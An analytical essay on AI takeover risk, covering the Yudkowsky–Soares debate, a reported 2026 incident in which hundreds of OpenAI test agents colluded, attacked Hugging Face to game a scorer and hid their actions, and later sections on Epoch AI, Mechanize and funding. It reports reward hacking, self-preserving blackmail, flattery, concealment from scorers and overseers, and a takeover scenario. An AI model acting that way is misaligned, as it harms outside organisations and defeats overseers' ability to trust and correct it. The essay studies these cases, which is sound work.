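This objection doesn't establish the book's conclusion either. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an advanced AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". To support that, they would have to show that almost every goal consistent with good behaviour in training would be disastrous, but the comparison with evolution shows only that training can produce surprising results.

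### Misbehaviour that looks human

In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of behaviour that they think reveal alien drives:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people and schemed.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
- The chatbot Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks.
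- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Some chatbots encouraged users' delusions or suicidal thoughts.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human, since Hitler was a real person. They add that the behaviour is rare, even though millions of people use AI every day in situations its training did not cover. They argue that if these systems had murderous goals, people should sometimes catch them plotting, but this rarely if ever happens.

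Yudkowsky and Soares think friendly behaviour is weak evidence about AI models' goals because developers trained the models until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison everyone. They accept that he could be, but think the idea is absurd without specific evidence.

Suspecting a friendly coworker of being a poisoner is absurd partly because people have long experience of coworkers and know that poisoners are extremely rare. Nobody has comparable experience of advanced AI. Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that a model has dangerous goals. She thinks a model with good goals would have a 99% chance of a friendly record in everyday use, and a dangerous one trained to seem friendly would have a 95% chance. A friendly record should then lower her estimate only to about 9.6%.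 The record would be much more informative if dangerous models often revealed their goals. The dispute is therefore about how well an AI with bad goals would hide them, and today's systems may be worse at this than later ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the strange behaviour of models when users feed them unusual inputs to defeat their safeguards. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect superintelligent systems to face inputs chosen to make them fail. But this view seems too optimistic, because criminals and hostile governments would have strong reasons to manipulate a powerful AI.

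AI motives may be dangerous even if they resemble human ones. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay called alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be likely to cause a disaster. Another replied that the claim about alien preferences is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so it was fair to attack it. Both points are reasonable, since refuting the claim would seriously damage the book's case but leave a more general argument for concern intact.

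Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. Moral similarity to humans is limited reassurance, since some humans have murdered millions of people when they had the power to, and a superintelligent AI might have no equals to hold it back. A third reader agreed that he would worry about any person or AI with more power than everyone else combined, but put the chance of one emerging within ten years at less than 0.001%. He was relying on a balance of power for safety, whatever the AIs' goals.

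### Whether developers get only one try

Barnett and colleagues' third argument is that companies can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing a version, watching for problems and fixing them. Language models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5, although nobody discovered a general solution to alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will fail when it matters most, once an AI is able to defeat humanity. Until then, developers can test the AI and change its goals. After that, it must never try to kill people, because it would succeed. Developers therefore have to test their ideas on weaker systems and hope they work the first time on a much stronger one.

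Barnett and colleagues object that there is no sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft, for instance, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which it can resist control in some situations but not others, and people can still observe and correct its faults. Similarly, if people used genetic engineering to become more intelligent over many generations, they would have many chances to notice problems before anyone became unstoppable.

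Yudkowsky and Soares also respond to the argument that slow progress would make AI safer. They imagine people enslaving unfriendly dragons, which wait until they are fully grown and then roast their captors. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

That is a fair criticism of the dragons, but the "one try" argument requires only that developers can't safely test how a system behaves when it could win, not that AI becomes powerful overnight. Suppose a series of models has eight faults that appear in ordinary use and two that appear only when a system could get away with them. If each round of corrections removes 90% of the remaining visible faults, an average of 0.008 will be left after three rounds, and the developer's safety record will look excellent even though both hidden faults remain.

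Gradual progress does help with hidden faults, because a moderately capable AI might overestimate its chances, try to seize control and fail, revealing the problem while people could still fix it. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that the middle stage matters. But correction could stop working if a system learned to resist it, and people might not notice when this happened. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay compared this to the history of our genus. Early humans were more intelligent than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until one further increase in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* transform the planet.

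The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed expert assessment of advanced AI, finds that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A car can be acceptably safe even if it sometimes fails, but Yudkowsky and Soares would say that superintelligence is different because a single failure could leave no chance to recover.

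### What would count as a test

Barnett and colleagues' most general complaint is that the book's theory can't be tested. They want a theory that also makes predictions about existing systems, so that observations could prove it wrong without an example of a hostile superintelligence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models or how easily developers would make them friendly, and then said that both were compatible with what they had always believed. The essay compares the book's method to theology because it uses parables and long chains of reasoning about beings that don't yet exist.

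Rosenberg and colleagues report that Stella, a participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment who was concerned about AI risk, was asked for the sceptics' best arguments. Stella wrote that arguments with many steps, vague concepts and no direct evidence are often wrong.

One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay disputed the claim, sometimes made by Yudkowsky's defenders, that he predicted the faults of modern AI. The reader pointed to much older examples of reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn a high score. In 1998, researchers described a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it earned a reward for riding towards a target but lost nothing for riding away. Predicting that AI systems would exploit badly designed rewards therefore earns Yudkowsky little credit, because specialists had already seen them do it.

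Other readers defended theoretical arguments, saying that if a danger arises only in very capable systems, the lack of examples in weaker ones doesn't refute it. One complained that when researchers produce deceptive behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. This is a good reason not to ignore theory, but a logically valid argument can still start from a false premise, so its premises need to be checked.

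Optimists' theories should also make testable predictions. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a theory of "human drives" explains AI misbehaviour better than one of alien drives. But humans comfort strangers, cheat in exams, blackmail each other and start wars, so this theory could explain almost anything an AI did. The claim that developers will be able to keep correcting superhuman systems is also hard to test, because those systems don't exist yet.

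The essay implies some testable predictions. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with clear precedents, such as flattery and reward hacking. If correction works as well as they suggest, serious misbehaviour should also become rarer or milder as developers learn from each version. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's worries should expect AI systems to get better at hiding misbehaviour and avoiding correction as they become more capable.

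Two people in the same discussion tried to settle their differences with a bet. The more worried one pointed out that money would be useless to him after a catastrophe, so the other would have to pay first and be repaid with a profit if nothing dramatic had happened. The sceptic offered $1,000 now in return for $2,000 at the end of 2034, adjusted for the growth of global stock markets. The worried person would gain on average only if he put the chance of never having to repay at more than 50%. But he thought money might lose its value through either human extinction or limitless abundance, so such a bet would test how fast AI changes the world and provide almost no evidence about whether its goals are good.

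### The attack on Hugging Face

A better test came in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay them but could remove confidential information from their report.

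OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into this way. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, obtaining private files that included database records.

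Early on 12 July, most of the agents in the attack stopped, many of them at the same time. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The agents already had a way to work out the correct answers. They attacked a real company largely to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they mistakenly believed would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the answers.

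Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most gave more than one:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
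| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to produce this classification and didn't have time to check it carefully. The same model had carried out about 5% of the attack. It often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The exact counts are therefore unreliable, although many of the agents' messages also show an interest in the scorer.

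The attack was a case of reward hacking, which supports one of Barnett and colleagues' predictions. It also fits their view that AI misbehaviour resembles human misbehaviour. Agents pressured each other to keep promises, and some ended their own runs early to gather information for the group. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

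How rare the behaviour was depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But among 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack, more than 90% took part. Misbehaviour that is rare among isolated agents can become common once they can encourage and help each other.

Some features of the test made misbehaviour more likely than in ordinary use. Many agents had an impossible task, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards against hacking to measure hacking ability. About 95% of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

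The episode is more troubling for the idea that repeated correction will keep AI safe. On 26 June an agent gained full control of an internal OpenAI system, which agents were also using to leave each other messages. Heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and worked on the weakness. It replaced the system on 6 July, erasing the messages, and approved new tests the next day. By 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate through the replacement, and by 13 July they had gained administrator access again. OpenAI's changes had addressed one weakness but not the agents' tendency to look for others.

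According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has also said at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Intrusions into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. OpenAI therefore had earlier warning signs. A defender of gradual correction could still say that the attack exposed a serious fault while the agents were far too weak to threaten humanity, and Barnett and colleagues expect people to learn from faults found at this stage. That defence holds only if OpenAI and its competitors can fix the cause.

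### Breaking rules for a task and seeking lasting power

An AI that breaks into a computer to finish a task is dangerous, but it does not necessarily want to take over. A takeover would require at least some systems to seek power that lasts beyond a single task, either because they value power itself or because it helps them achieve other goals.

Most of the July evidence suggests that the agents had a narrower aim, which was to get good scores or help other agents get them. One agent that had coordinated hundreds of others hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test. When it found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Some agents also cut short their own runs for the group, which doesn't fit a simple picture in which every AI tries to preserve itself.

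Some agents refused to go further. One avoided the attack entirely because it recognised malicious activity. Another objected that emailing a researcher for access to data would be manipulation, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. But ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting the misconduct to a human, and none of those agents reported it.

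Some of the behaviour would also be useful for seeking power. Agents collected login details without a specific use for them, looked for ways to increase the group's general abilities, and left their work for others to continue. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted the earlier agents' method for proving their identity. The group's methods outlasted many of its members, but this doesn't show that any agent had planned for the long term.

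The cooperation also weakens Barnett's argument that AIs would have little reason to unite, but mainly as it applies to copies of one model. OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some situations, and copies with similar tasks had little to disagree about. The July attack is much weaker evidence that AIs from competing companies would cooperate.

The agents' attempts at concealment are harder to interpret. In about 7% of the records, agents disguised what they had done. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and they seldom reasoned about deceiving people. But the investigators were reading some of the same records as the scorer, so a method developed to fool it could also mislead a human.

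Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had expected a few agents trying to steal answers, but found a large group willing to make sacrifices for a shared project. She fears that future agents could secretly keep such a group running inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's research. They might then seize power from governments and armed forces that had come to depend on them.

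"Fifty per cent of the way" can't be measured, because nobody knows how far there is to go or whether the remaining steps are harder. Cotra also forecasts, more precisely, that leading systems will probably be able to set up such a hidden group within six months, by about the end of February 2027. As one reader of her essay noted, this is much less than a takeover in that time. Another reader doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, because the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks.

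That reader's explanation fits the evidence well, but it is only partly reassuring. An AI that will do almost anything to complete a task might seek lasting power if its task had no natural end, such as maximising a company's profits. The July agents ignored important limits to get a good score. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

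### How close current systems are to escaping control

According to a summary by AI Governance Tracker, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report finds that today's AI systems are not yet capable enough for humans to lose control of them completely, though they are gaining some of the abilities needed for that to happen. It also warns that developers may miss dangerous abilities before release, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and some exploit loopholes in tests. The report came out in February, several months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack doesn't contradict the report's conclusion, since the agents lost their access within days, but it is further evidence of the improvement the report describes.

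The best shared crux from the 2023 experiment sets a more specific standard. In the short version of the question, Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether METR would determine by 2030 that leading models were "capable of producing effective plans for how to achieve autonomous replication", "effective at acquiring resources" and "capable of avoiding being shut down 'in the wild'". The first condition requires only an effective plan, so it is easier to meet than actual replication.

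| Condition | Evidence from July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective plans for replication | Agents passed work to other agents, but OpenAI had launched those agents itself | Not shown |
| Effective at acquiring resources | Agents obtained working login details, internet access and access to other organisations' computers | Largely |
| Able to avoid shutdown in the wild | Many runs ended at once, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents | No |
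| METR determines that models have all three | METR staff investigated the attack, but this was not one of their agreed questions | No |

The attack therefore doesn't resolve the question as a "yes". It comes closest on resources, although stolen login details that stop working within days are much less useful than money or computers an AI could keep. The agents also weren't trying to copy themselves or survive, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence that they couldn't have.

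The same experiment included a related question about power-seeking, which required evidence of "actual capability for sustained deception of human experts". The July attack falls well short of that too, because the agents aimed most of their deception at an automated scorer.

The attack by 700 agents doesn't meet the formal conditions, but it is the kind of real demonstration that the sceptics in the experiment had asked for. It should make sceptics more worried if they had thought that AI agents would not cooperate on a large unauthorised project. Those who had expected such incidents, but also expected people to stop them, have less reason to change their estimates.

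The researchers labelled the question on replication "Evidence of misalignment", but it is only about what AI systems can do. A model might be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown without trying to. The July agents, by contrast, were clearly willing to exceed their instructions but had not shown that they could survive once people cut them off. A takeover would require both the willingness and the ability, so even a "yes" from METR before 2030 would not settle the dispute about AI goals.

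## Epoch AI and the Mechanize departures

People who think an AI takeover is unlikely have less reason to slow AI down, and some researchers at Epoch AI acted on that view. In April 2025, three of them announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, did not join them, but he wrote that he too supported faster AI development. Critics accused the founders of using money meant for AI safety to work against it. The critics produced no evidence that anyone had misused a grant, but their complaint that Epoch had left some of its supporters poorly informed was better founded.

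### What Epoch set out to do

Seven researchers founded Epoch in 2022, with Sevilla as director and Tamay Besiroglu as associate director. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*, they wanted to clarify when and how people would develop transformative AI, meaning AI that could affect society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They hoped the answers would help grant-makers, policymakers and technical researchers plan. They had already collected data on the computing power behind more than 100 AI models.

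A reader of the announcement could easily have linked Epoch with AI safety, although it contains no promise to slow AI down or prevent a takeover. Epoch worked closely with Open Philanthropy and had one of its staff, Tom Davidson, as an adviser. A footnote cited an argument by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research that the speed of AI takeoff matters greatly for alignment.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also been by far the largest donor. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants that add up to about $48 million since June 2022. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of work on AI risk, gave $600,000 in January 2025. Epoch also does paid work for governments, investment firms and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

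Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. This makes sense as a hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the industry it studies.

Epoch AI (2026) counts more than 100 publications and other outputs in 2025, when it had 21 full-time staff. These outputs include a database that uses satellite images and building permits to track large data centres, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of tests so that people can still compare models after individual tests become too easy. Its economic model, GATE, describes how automation could pay for further investment in automation. In some versions, this leads to explosive growth, and more than a fifth of each year's economic output is reinvested in AI.

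People with very different views of the risk use this work. For example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the index to estimate the recent rate of software progress for a new forecasting model.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known benchmark, caused a dispute about openness before Mechanize was announced. Epoch introduced the benchmark, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had managed less than 2%, as Fortune (2025) reported. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

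According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and most of the solutions, and Epoch needed its written permission to share them with anyone else. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. These would help detect cheating, because a model trained on the other solutions should do much worse on those 50.

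An Epoch contractor's post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, made the arrangement widely known in January 2025. It argued that before people agree to do work, they should know whether it might help make AI more capable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and the post claimed that most thought only Epoch would use the problems.

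Besiroglu apologised and explained that a contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. But Epoch acknowledged in its clarification that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla later admitted that Epoch had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they explicitly asked.

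The contract therefore explains why the public found out late, but not why so many contributors did. Epoch gave OpenAI better access than other AI companies and then let people judge OpenAI's results without knowing about that advantage, though none of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Sevilla has since promised to tell all contributors who is paying, keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them.

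### The founding of Mechanize

Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize in mid-April 2025. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two planned to stay for about another month. Sevilla later wrote that Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create the company, which suggests a fourth person joined them.

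The founders planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise job tasks, and to produce tests and training data. They thought existing models were too unreliable to do most of this work, especially when it required acting independently or following a long plan. On its website, the company put the potential market at total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Besiroglu said they would begin with white-collar work, which doesn't require robots.

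The plan followed from what the founders already believed about AI. Barnett called the company a big bet on their view that AI's main value would come from "broad automation". If they are also right that automation will make people much richer and that AIs will have little reason to seize power by force, speeding up automation brings large benefits sooner and adds little danger. The company looks reckless to someone who thinks a takeover is fairly likely.

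Besiroglu argued that wages could rise because human workers would be more valuable in jobs that AI couldn't do. That is an odd defence of a company that wants to automate every job. He added that if wages fell, people would still have other income, such as rents and welfare payments. Barnett makes much the same argument as this second one, which is more consistent with the company's goal.

People at Epoch drew different conclusions from its data. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own. Sevilla shared the Mechanize founders' scepticism about takeover but stayed at Epoch because he thought he could do more good there than at a leading AI company. So although doubt about takeover made Mechanize easier to justify, it doesn't by itself explain why its founders started it.

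### What Sevilla believes

During the argument over Mechanize, Sevilla wrote that he was "not very concerned about violent AI takeover", though he was concerned about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment. He also wrote that on balance he supported faster AI development so that people could benefit sooner. He gave no probability of takeover, and "not very concerned" could describe someone who puts the risk at 0.1% or at 3%.

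He explained that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more and events unfolded. He had tried to be open about this, but he changed his mind often, and explaining every change took a lot of time. He was speaking only for himself, since Epoch's staff held a range of views, and he thought this range helped them work out what would happen. He said Epoch's research was also useful to people who disagreed with him, noting that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series about the rapid approach of AGI, both relied heavily on it.

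His worry about gradual disempowerment is in tension with his support for fast automation. If people lose influence because institutions adapt too slowly, faster automation gives those institutions less time to adapt. He could still hold both views if he thought the benefits of speed were large enough.

He emphasised a personal benefit. He wanted himself, his friends and his family to live to enjoy what AI could do, and for some of his older relatives it might matter greatly whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. He would not accept a 100-year delay even if he believed it would reduce the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%. He would seriously consider the delay if it made a bad outcome 100 times less likely. He did not think anyone faced such a choice, and the 15% was part of the hypothetical, not his own estimate.

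A rough calculation shows how this reasoning depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 7% of the people now alive would then die because of a ten-year delay. Someone who cared only about people alive today should accept the delay only if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 7 percentage points. Halving a 20% risk would be enough, but if the risk was 0.12%, even eliminating it would not be. Someone who also cared about future generations might wait for a much smaller reduction.

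Some critics thought someone in Sevilla's position should not favour his own family, just as a politician should not give extra weight to a law's effects on her mother. A defender replied that Epoch could hardly speed up AI for Sevilla's relatives alone. Anything it did would affect everyone now alive, so the choice was between present and future people. Another commenter pointed out that people over about 50 have more to gain from faster AI than young people do, so concern for older relatives could still lead someone to accept too much risk for everyone else. That objection seems fair, although the critics might have minded Sevilla's motives less if he had wanted AI to slow down.

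### The argument about safety money

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, gave the harshest public response, calling Besiroglu a "traitor". Others accused the founders of accepting money for AI safety and now using the results to make AI more capable.

Barnett denied this, writing that he had never redirected money intended for slowing AI and that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding. As far as he knew, slowing AI was not a goal of the grant that paid his salary at Epoch. He added that the founders did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from their earlier jobs. He thought it absurd that a researcher should owe permanent loyalty to the opinions of a past employer's donors.

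The critic who had made the accusation then corrected part of it, saying the donors were better described as wanting to understand trends in AI without accidentally speeding them up, and had not necessarily wanted to slow AI down. Another critic noted that "meaningful" use could mean many things, but Barnett objected to people treating an accusation as credible when nobody had given evidence for it.

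Epoch had run pilot projects on benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, which are close to what Mechanize set out to build. Sevilla has written that Epoch might negotiate a fair price with staff who want to make money from work they did there. This is a general policy and is not evidence that Mechanize bought anything. The founders' expertise is harder to separate from Epoch, because they could not forget what they had learned there about AI's weaknesses.

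One commenter compared the founders to a lawyer who spends years building skills and a reputation at an environmental charity and then takes a lucrative job with a timber company. She might not break any rules, but the charity's supporters would understandably feel cheated. The commenter still leaned towards thinking Barnett had done nothing wrong, and suggested that any obligation should last for a limited time, like the restrictions on some government officials who move to private jobs.

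Such a rule would be hard to write, because a forecaster can keep a document secret but can't stop using her general understanding of AI. One of the founders' defenders asked whether people who leave OpenAI because they fear its technology should use what they learned there only in ways OpenAI would approve of, which few people worried about AI would want.

Critics had a stronger argument about trust. Forecasters learn a lot from private conversations, and people may share less with someone who might later use it to build a company they consider dangerous. One critic concluded that forecasting groups should be more careful about whom they hire. An Epoch employee replied that this would create an "intellectual bubble", and that the AI safety community should not rely only on committed safety advocates for its forecasts.

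The employee's concern is serious. If Epoch hired only people who put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, the median estimate among its new staff would exceed 10% whatever the evidence showed. The critic answered that people should listen to good forecasters regardless of their opinions, but that donors could decline to fund those likely to do harm. That distinction is reasonable, though if enough donors applied it, sceptical forecasters would struggle to find jobs.

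### What donors knew

One commenter noted that in February 2023 Epoch was raising money to operate until September 2025. Epoch's views could therefore move away from a donor's before it spent the donation. The commenter asked whether Epoch should offer to return unspent money in such cases, but recognised that donors had probably received the research they paid for.

Donors did have some warning. Barnett had argued publicly against the usual case for violent takeover in 2024, and in January 2025 Sevilla had called slowing AI a mistake. But these were individuals' comments, which a donor could easily have missed. Epoch described its position on AI progress much more clearly in June 2025, when Sevilla wrote that its staff were split on whether advancing AI would benefit society and that the organisation was "decidedly neutral". A similar statement before the dispute would have prevented some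 of the confusion.

One critic predicted that the departures would make it harder for Epoch to raise money. Its biggest donor has since become more generous:

| Period | Grants from Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|
| June 2022 to April 2024 | $13.2 million |
| March and April 2025 | $8.6 million |
| March to October 2026 | $26.1 million |

A $22.7 million grant in October 2026 was larger than all its grants from 2022 to 2025 combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives heavily to work on existential risk, also gave Epoch $646,000 in 2026. Sevilla's views and the founding of Mechanize were public by then. These donors evidently still thought Epoch's work was worth funding, although the grants don't show what they thought of Mechanize.

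### Facts and guesses about motive

Most of the facts about the departures are public, but some of the accusations rest on assumptions about what people intended or what might have happened otherwise.

| Accusation | Public record | Unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Safety donors paid to speed up AI | Open Philanthropy funded Epoch, and some of its staff left to automate work | That grant-funded research gave Mechanize a large advantage |
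| Epoch misled its donors | Its founding announcement took no side on AI progress, and its director later became more sceptical of the risks | That Epoch meant to mislead them, or that they would have refused to give |
| Epoch favoured OpenAI | OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems, and Epoch told the public late | That OpenAI trained on them, or that Epoch wanted to inflate its scores |
| The founders doubt the risks because they profit from AI | They have a financial interest in automation | That this interest produced their doubts |

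The last accusation is the hardest to test. One commenter set out three possibilities. The founders might think their company is harmful and run it anyway for their own benefit. They might want to run it and so have persuaded themselves that it is harmless. Or they might have reached their view of the risks honestly and then acted on it. The commenter thought the founders' long record of scepticism was hard to reconcile with the first two.

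The timing partly supports this. Barnett made his argument about trade and law in July 2024, nine months before the launch, so he did not invent it to answer Mechanize's critics. But people can adopt convenient beliefs before they start a company, and a belief is harder to abandon once a business depends on it. This is a reason to be more cautious about what the founders have written since 2025, while still judging the arguments themselves.

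Sevilla's case is different because he turned down chances to join major AI laboratories and stayed at a nonprofit. Epoch earns money from AI companies, but it also depends heavily on a donor that takes AI risk seriously. It would be hard to predict from those incentives which way his views would lean.

Sevilla has written that Epoch's mission rests on the belief that people will make better decisions, on average, if they know more about AI. A reader of the online version of *What is Epoch?* wondered how well that belief held up after three well-informed staff members made what the reader considered an "incredibly bad decision". Their decision counts against the belief only if founding Mechanize was a mistake, which the two sides dispute. But it does show that better data about AI trends won't necessarily lead people to agree on what to do.

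### Epoch and Mechanize in 2026

Epoch AI spent much of 2026 on questions that matter to both sides. In February it reported that the tasks in tests of economically valuable work were too self-contained to indicate full automation. In autumn it estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year and that planned computing capacity could support more AI agents than there are workers in the United States. In October it concluded that AI could "not yet" automate AI research, a step central to the fast scenarios that worry the AI Futures Project.

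Epoch also planned to work that year on new mathematical tests based on unsolved problems and on a benchmark of complete software projects, which it was developing with METR. It still works with OpenAI, which it lists as its partner for a 2026 audit of the FrontierMath data. Takeover itself was not among its main priorities for the year. Epoch mostly measures how fast AI is improving and spreading, and leaves others to judge what goals a powerful system would have.

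Epoch's leaders are also more divided about the risk than Sevilla's remarks might suggest. Epoch became independent of its parent charity in early 2025, and by January 2026 its four-person board included Ajeya Cotra, who was later alarmed by the Hugging Face attack. Sevilla made his remarks about violent takeover 15 months before that attack, so he may think differently now.

Mechanize has so far focused on coding rather than the whole economy. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* describes it as a builder of training environments for AI coding agents, with 30 to 50 employees. In April 2026, Mechanize announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. SignalBase's *Mechanize raises $9.1M seed round* gives the same amount but names different investors, including Nat Friedman, who had also paid for a pilot of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. If SignalBase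 is right, Mechanize and FrontierMath shared a backer, but that doesn't mean Mechanize used the benchmark.

Mechanize's founders have continued to argue against the case for doom, most fully in their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. But the company's focus on coding makes it harder to rely on AI spreading slowly through ordinary jobs to keep its work safe, because leading AI laboratories can use better coding agents in their own research first. One critic warned in 2025 that nobody could automate the whole economy without also speeding up the race to build superhuman AI researchers. If the AI Futures Project is right about how quickly AI research could accelerate, Mechanize may be contributing to the kind of sudden change its founders consider unlikely.

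## How risk estimates change what forecasters and funders work on

Doubts about takeover made it easier for Mechanize's founders to speed up automation, but a probability alone doesn't determine what someone should work on. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may want to spend more on reducing it than someone who puts it at 20%, if she thinks the work is more effective or that too few people are doing it.

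### From a probability to a priority

A funder comparing projects can start with a simple product:

expected benefit = probability of catastrophe × share of that risk the project removes × loss if the catastrophe happens

She then subtracts the project's costs and the value of any AI benefits it delays. The share of risk a project removes depends on how tractable the problem is and how many people already work on it, since early researchers usually take the most promising ideas.

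Suppose every doubling of total spending on a risk removes 5% of it. An extra $10 million is about a seventh of a doubling if the field already has $100 million, but only about a seventieth if it has $1 billion. These numbers are invented:

| Risk | Money already spent | Risk removed by another $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 billion | 0.014 percentage points |
| 20% | $100 million | 0.14 points |
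| 2% | $100 million | 0.014 points |
| 0.12% | $100 million | 0.0008 points |

Spending the money on a 2% risk does as much good here as spending it on a 20% risk that already has ten times the funding. The last row uses the median sceptic's estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, reducing the risk by 0.0008 percentage points would save about 66,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $150 each. This calculation illustrates the case for precaution, which some sceptics in that experiment listed among the best arguments for concern. But if the research didn't reduce the risk, even a 20% chance of catastrophe would not justify funding it.

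Safety research need not delay AI by much, but a long pause could lead to many more deaths if AI would have cured diseases. Whether the risk is 0.12% or 20% therefore matters much more when deciding on a pause than when deciding on a research grant, and people at opposite ends of that range could agree on the grant.

### When the choice of forecaster reverses the verdict

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) shows how much can depend on whose forecasts a funder uses. Clancy, then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, studied engineered pandemics rather than AI takeover. He asked whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science, given that new discoveries might let terrorists design deadlier viruses.

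His model compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year. The pause costs people some income and health for decades, but it also postpones by a year the "time of perils", when engineered viruses become a serious threat. He worked out the yearly dangers from forecasts in the XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death from engineered pandemics | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
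| Good done by $1 of science, compared with giving $1 to someone earning $50,000 (ignoring extinction) | 68 times | 48 times |
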